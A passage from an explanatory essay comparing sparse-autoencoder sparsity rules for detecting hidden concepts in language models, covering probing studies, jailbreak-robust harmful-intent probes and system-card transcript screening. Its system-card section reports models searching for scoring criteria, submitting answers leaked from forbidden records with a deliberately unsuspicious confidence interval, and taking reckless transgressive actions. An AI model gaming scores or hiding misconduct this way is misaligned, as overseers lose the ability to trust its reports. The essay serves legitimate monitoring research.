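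| Busy | 2.4 | 35th | Dropped | Kept |
| Quiet | 1.2 | 9th | Kept | Dropped |

Top-K can miss a fairly strong signal when many stronger concepts are active on the same token, while a threshold can miss a weak signal even when few other concepts are active. Which rule is safer depends on where the signals of interest tend to occur. An agent that plans, calls tools and tracks instructions at the same time probably produces many tokens with a large number of active concepts, so a threshold would suit it better. Top-K would be better for a model that represents its reasons for an action only weakly.

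Looser settings would keep both signals, but they have drawbacks. With k = 40, Top-K keeps the latent on the busy token but also activates eight more latents on the quiet one, whatever they are. Lowering the shared threshold to 1 lets in weak scores from every latent. JumpReLU could lower the threshold for the concealment latent alone, but training will lower it only if the latent's weak scores reduce the reconstruction error enough to offset the penalty.

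None of the three rules depends on how relevant a concept is to safety. If a latent for concealment and a latent for "noun" reduce reconstruction error equally, training treats them the same. Any of the rules could therefore miss a concept that matters greatly to an auditor but accounts for little of the activation.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and trained classifiers on the last token's activation. Five standard methods, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and a small neural network, used the raw activation. The SAE probe used logistic regression on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed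 most between positive and negative training examples.

Each classifier's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The rule that selects which latents stay active limits the AUC a single latent can reach. Suppose the rule sets a latent to zero on 30% of positive texts, and the latent is never active on negative ones. The missed texts tie with every negative text, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

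Kantamneni and colleagues compared two hypothetical practitioners who choose a method for each task using only validation data, one with access to SAE probes and one without. They did this because training many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test data could easily make SAEs look good. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner with access to SAE probes chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks and had a slightly lower average test score than the other.

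The researchers expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a short list of meaningful latents leaves less room to fit noise. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language or by naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

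The SAE probes at least let the researchers look for the reason. In one task, the probe had to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the test sentences were in a different language from the training sentences. Of the probe's eight latents, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the latents by relevance from their descriptions, and keeping only the top one raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024.

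Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs with a larger L0 gave better probes, while dictionary width hardly mattered, so they used the largest available L0 at each width. This favours a large budget for detecting known concepts, although, as with sparse probing earlier, a trained probe hides the false positives that a large budget brings.

The study provides less evidence about selection rules. The SAEs for Gemma used JumpReLU, while those for a replication on Llama 3.1 8B used Top-K, so any difference between the rules can't be separated from differences between the models. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. If so, the better reconstruction of BatchTopK and JumpReLU is weak evidence that they make better detectors.

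Another large test supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues, whose work Peng, Movva and colleagues summarise, generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts and compared methods for detecting those concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

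In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect whether a user was asking the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for help with something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even if it contained a successful jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals.

The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and ordinary instructions from another. A second test set of 3,850 examples came from other sources and included harmless prompts that look harmful and jailbreaks absent from the training data. To make the task harder, the researchers also turned some harmful texts into harmless requests, for example by asking the model only to put the text into capitals.

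The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the second test set. The best single SAE latent did worse. Probes with at least five latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well to the new prompts, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. It helped most at low L0, possibly because a small budget leaves little room for chat-specific concepts unless the training data give them enough weight.

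Some of the gap comes from information the SAE loses. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction generally did slightly worse than one trained on the original activation. The rest is harder to explain. The SAE may have failed to learn the concept, or Gemma may represent harmful intent as a blend of too many concepts for a few latents to capture, though a linear probe can combine them. Smith and colleagues also mention a study by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

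The SAE was useful for checking the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such formatting differences before training either kind of probe, so the SAE also helped improve the training data for the linear probe, which outperformed the SAE probe. An SAE may not be necessary to find such flaws, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

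The DeepMind team trained Top-K and JumpReLU SAEs on the same chat model, but compared them only on reconstruction and interpretability. When the team weighted each latent by how often it was active, nearly every design had less interpretable latents at larger L0s. The exception was a version of JumpReLU with an extra penalty on latents that are active very often, which became more interpretable again at high L0. A budget that is good for a probe may therefore give an auditor more latents to read and make them harder to interpret.

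### What the probing results leave open

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects that these experiments really test whether classifiers become more robust when they depend on only a few concepts, not how good the SAE is. If that idea is false, even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, replies that a slightly worse result would not have worried him, but that a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts.

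Another commenter on the DeepMind post points out that a latent may match the model's own concept and still fail the test. The model's concept of "harmful intent" could differ slightly from the one in the labelled data, and a supervised probe will always learn the labelled version. It would be fairer to test whether the latent predicts what the model does next, such as refusing. An audit should arguably look for the model's own version of the concept.

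Peng, Movva and colleagues go further and argue that the negative results do not apply to discovery at all. A supervised probe needs a concept to start from, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidates. Researchers have used such lists to find concepts that predict interest in news headlines, and to see what a model represents while it adds numbers or finishes a poem. Probes cannot generate candidates, but SAEs are not the only method that can. Marks notes that searching text by meaning was a good baseline in an auditing game, in which teams look for a model's hidden objective. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a co-author of the DeepMind study, thinks it is still unclear whether SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

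Goodfire, an interpretability company, also disputes the negative results for known concepts. In an article on using SAE probes to find personal information in text, it argues that most evaluations may understate the practical value of SAEs because they used clean labels and test data close to the training data. This objection applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested both noisy labels and shifted data. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the method.

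Marks sees most promise in a case between detection and discovery, where people know which concept they want but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model's answer might depend on its estimate of what is true or on its prediction of what the user believes. If the two agree on every labelled example, a supervised probe cannot distinguish them. An SAE might have a separate latent for each, and a person could pick the right one by reading the texts that activate it.

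This is also where mixing under a small budget could do the most damage, because the user needs to separate two concepts that usually occur together. The SAE has an advantage over the probe because it trains on a much broader range of text, where one concept may appear without the other more often. Whether it separates them depends more on the average budget and the total number of latents than on whether the number of active latents varies between tokens.

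### SAEs in system cards

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show SAEs in use for both detection and discovery. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic describes trying out SAE latents and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. By April, in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was using latents to screen transcripts from the model's training on a large scale. The procedure had five steps:

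1. List concepts of interest, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), and find latents for them with pairs of contrasting texts.
2. Sample transcripts from training and record the highest activation of each latent on each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that value is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
4. Use Claude to group the flagged transcripts, and discard groups where the latent was active for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception.
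5. Filter the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and review the worst by hand.

The method tolerates occasional misses because it takes the highest activation over a whole transcript, so the latent needs to survive selection only once. False alarms are the bigger problem, which is why so much of the procedure is filtering. If the screen used 50 independent latents, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the 1% cutoff on at least one.

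For a fairly common latent, the calibration cutoff is stricter than the SAE's own selection rule, so the rule makes little difference. But if a latent is inactive on more than 99% of the calibration transcripts, its cutoff is zero, and any activation that the selection rule allows is flagged. Concealment and sabotage are likely to be this rare, so the choice between a fixed and an adaptive budget matters most for the concepts auditors most want to detect.

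In one transcript that the screen flagged, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. In one of the incidents that Anthropic studied in more detail, a user had told the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. A search that was too broad returned the answer anyway. The model submitted it and chose a confidence interval wide enough not to look suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

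No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the leak was an accident. That may well be right, but inactive latents are weaker evidence than active ones, because the latents could have been outranked, below threshold, absorbed or mixed. To rely on inactive latents, an auditor would need to know how often they miss real cases, and for a rare concept there may be few real cases to test them on.

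Active latents must also be interpreted carefully. When Anthropic strongly amplified a latent for unsafe and risky code in a model that was searching for login credentials, the model became more likely to stop and refuse. The latent seems to represent both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so its activity does not show that the model is about to misbehave.

Anthropic used probes built from contrasting prompts, and a model trained to describe activations in words, to measure whether Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested. This fits the evidence that known concepts are better suited to direct methods. Anthropic reports that its SAE sits about two-thirds of the way through the model but does not give the selection rule or L0, so the case studies are not evidence for one rule over another.

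Later cards still draw on the model's internals. In June 2026, Anthropic used automated monitoring of activations on Claude Mythos 5 and concluded that the model had some awareness that its reckless actions were transgressive. SAEs are now one tool among several. Anthropic (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, and wrote that it had learned a great deal from SAEs but that they "don't speak for themselves". Barez and colleagues doubt that current methods for reading a model's internals are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

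### The choices behind Gemma Scope 2

Because training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, many outside auditors will use published ones, and with them the sparsity budget their developers chose. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs all use JumpReLU, whereas the earlier Llama Scope SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues tested use Top-K.

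McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it reconstructs slightly better than other designs at equal sparsity and lets the designer penalise particular latents for being active too often. With an aggressive version of that penalty, they eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also trained with a Matryoshka loss, which Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes as a measure against absorption. The release combines thresholds for individual latents with nesting, and addresses three of the four failures in the table above.

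The sparsity penalty, however, is λ · (2/T) · (L0 − T)², which rescales the earlier JumpReLU penalty that aims at a target count T. If it applies to each token, as the formula suggests, it has the same mild tendency to equalise counts across tokens. With T = 50, one more active latent adds about 4λ to the loss on a token that already has 100, but lowers the loss by about 2.4λ on a token that has only 20. A latent whose concept occurs mainly on tokens with many active latents would therefore end up with a higher threshold than it would under a penalty that rose by the same amount for every active latent. The effect is milder than Top-K's, because the thresholds are fixed after training and a token can still exceed the target, but it works against the signals on these tokens that a threshold ought to protect.

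The published L0 targets range from 10 to 150. Google DeepMind recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 latents with an L0 between 30 and 60 for finding latents connected to a behaviour. This L0 is well below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favoured for two smaller models, though the figures are not directly comparable because the models and training methods differ. As noted earlier, nesting should if anything raise the number of latents needed. An auditor who finds nothing at the recommended setting therefore has good reason to repeat the search at an L0 of 150.

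McDougall and colleagues list detecting deceptive planning and hidden goals among the open problems that the release might help with, rather than claiming a proven method for audits. They also note that researchers still disagree about how to measure SAE quality.

### Reading the score before selection

Anyone who already knows which latent they want can skip the selection rule and read the encoder's score directly. The concealment latent's scores of 2.4 and 1.2 are both available before Top-K or a threshold discards one of them. The user can then set a cutoff, low if a miss would be harmful and high if there is little time to check false alarms.

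This solves the problem of being outranked or falling below a threshold, but it does not change what the latent detects, which the budget already affected during training. If a more specific latent has absorbed part of a concept, the encoder has learned to keep the broad latent's score low on those cases. If the latent mixes concealment with computer security, its score does not separate the two.

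Because the unselected score is a weighted sum of the entries of the activation x, a latent read this way is a linear probe whose direction came from reconstruction instead of labels. A linear probe trained on all the unselected scores can't draw any boundary that a linear probe on x couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With enough labelled examples, there is little reason to use the SAE, which may be part of why SAE probes so rarely won in the studies above.

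A supervised probe on x avoids the SAE's budget, provided its labels do not come from the SAE. An auditor might, for example, find a latent for concealment, collect the texts on which it is active, and train a probe on them. If absorption had kept the latent inactive on texts about deleted log files, those texts would be missing from the positive examples or, worse, included among the negative ones. The probe would then miss the same cases as the latent. Labelling some texts independently of the latent, including texts that fit its description but do not activate it, would help expose the problem.

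Discovery requires selection because a dictionary of 262,000 latents gives 262,000 scores on every token, too many for anyone to read. The sparsity rule determines which few dozen the auditor looks at, so its assumption about concepts per token has the most practical effect in discovery.

### Choosing for each task

For a known concept with good labels, a linear probe tested on data from new sources is the best choice. It requires no assumption about how many concepts a token holds. An SAE can still help find flaws in the training data.

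An SAE may be worth using when the concept is known but the labels cannot separate it from something else. The average budget should err on the large side, because a latent that mixes the two would not separate them either. The user can read the latent's score before selection to avoid losing weak signals. The choice between a fixed and an adaptive budget then matters only through its effect on training.

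For discovery, it is safer to assume that the number of concepts varies, provided the average budget is adequate. A threshold keeps a strong activation however many other concepts are active on the token, and separate thresholds allow for latents whose scores have different scales. Nesting guards against systematic gaps that pooling over tokens cannot fill. A Top-K SAE is still useful as a check, particularly for weak activations and tokens with little activity, where a threshold is most likely to miss something. If safety-relevant concepts occurred mainly in those cases, Top-K would be the better first choice.

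Researchers could test this directly by training models to have known hidden behaviours, then training Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on each model at the same measured L0s. For each type of SAE, they would count how many planted concepts auditors find in a fixed time, and how often the matching latents miss new examples at a given false alarm rate. Reporting the misses separately for tokens with many concepts and tokens with few would show whether the fixed budget or the threshold caused them.
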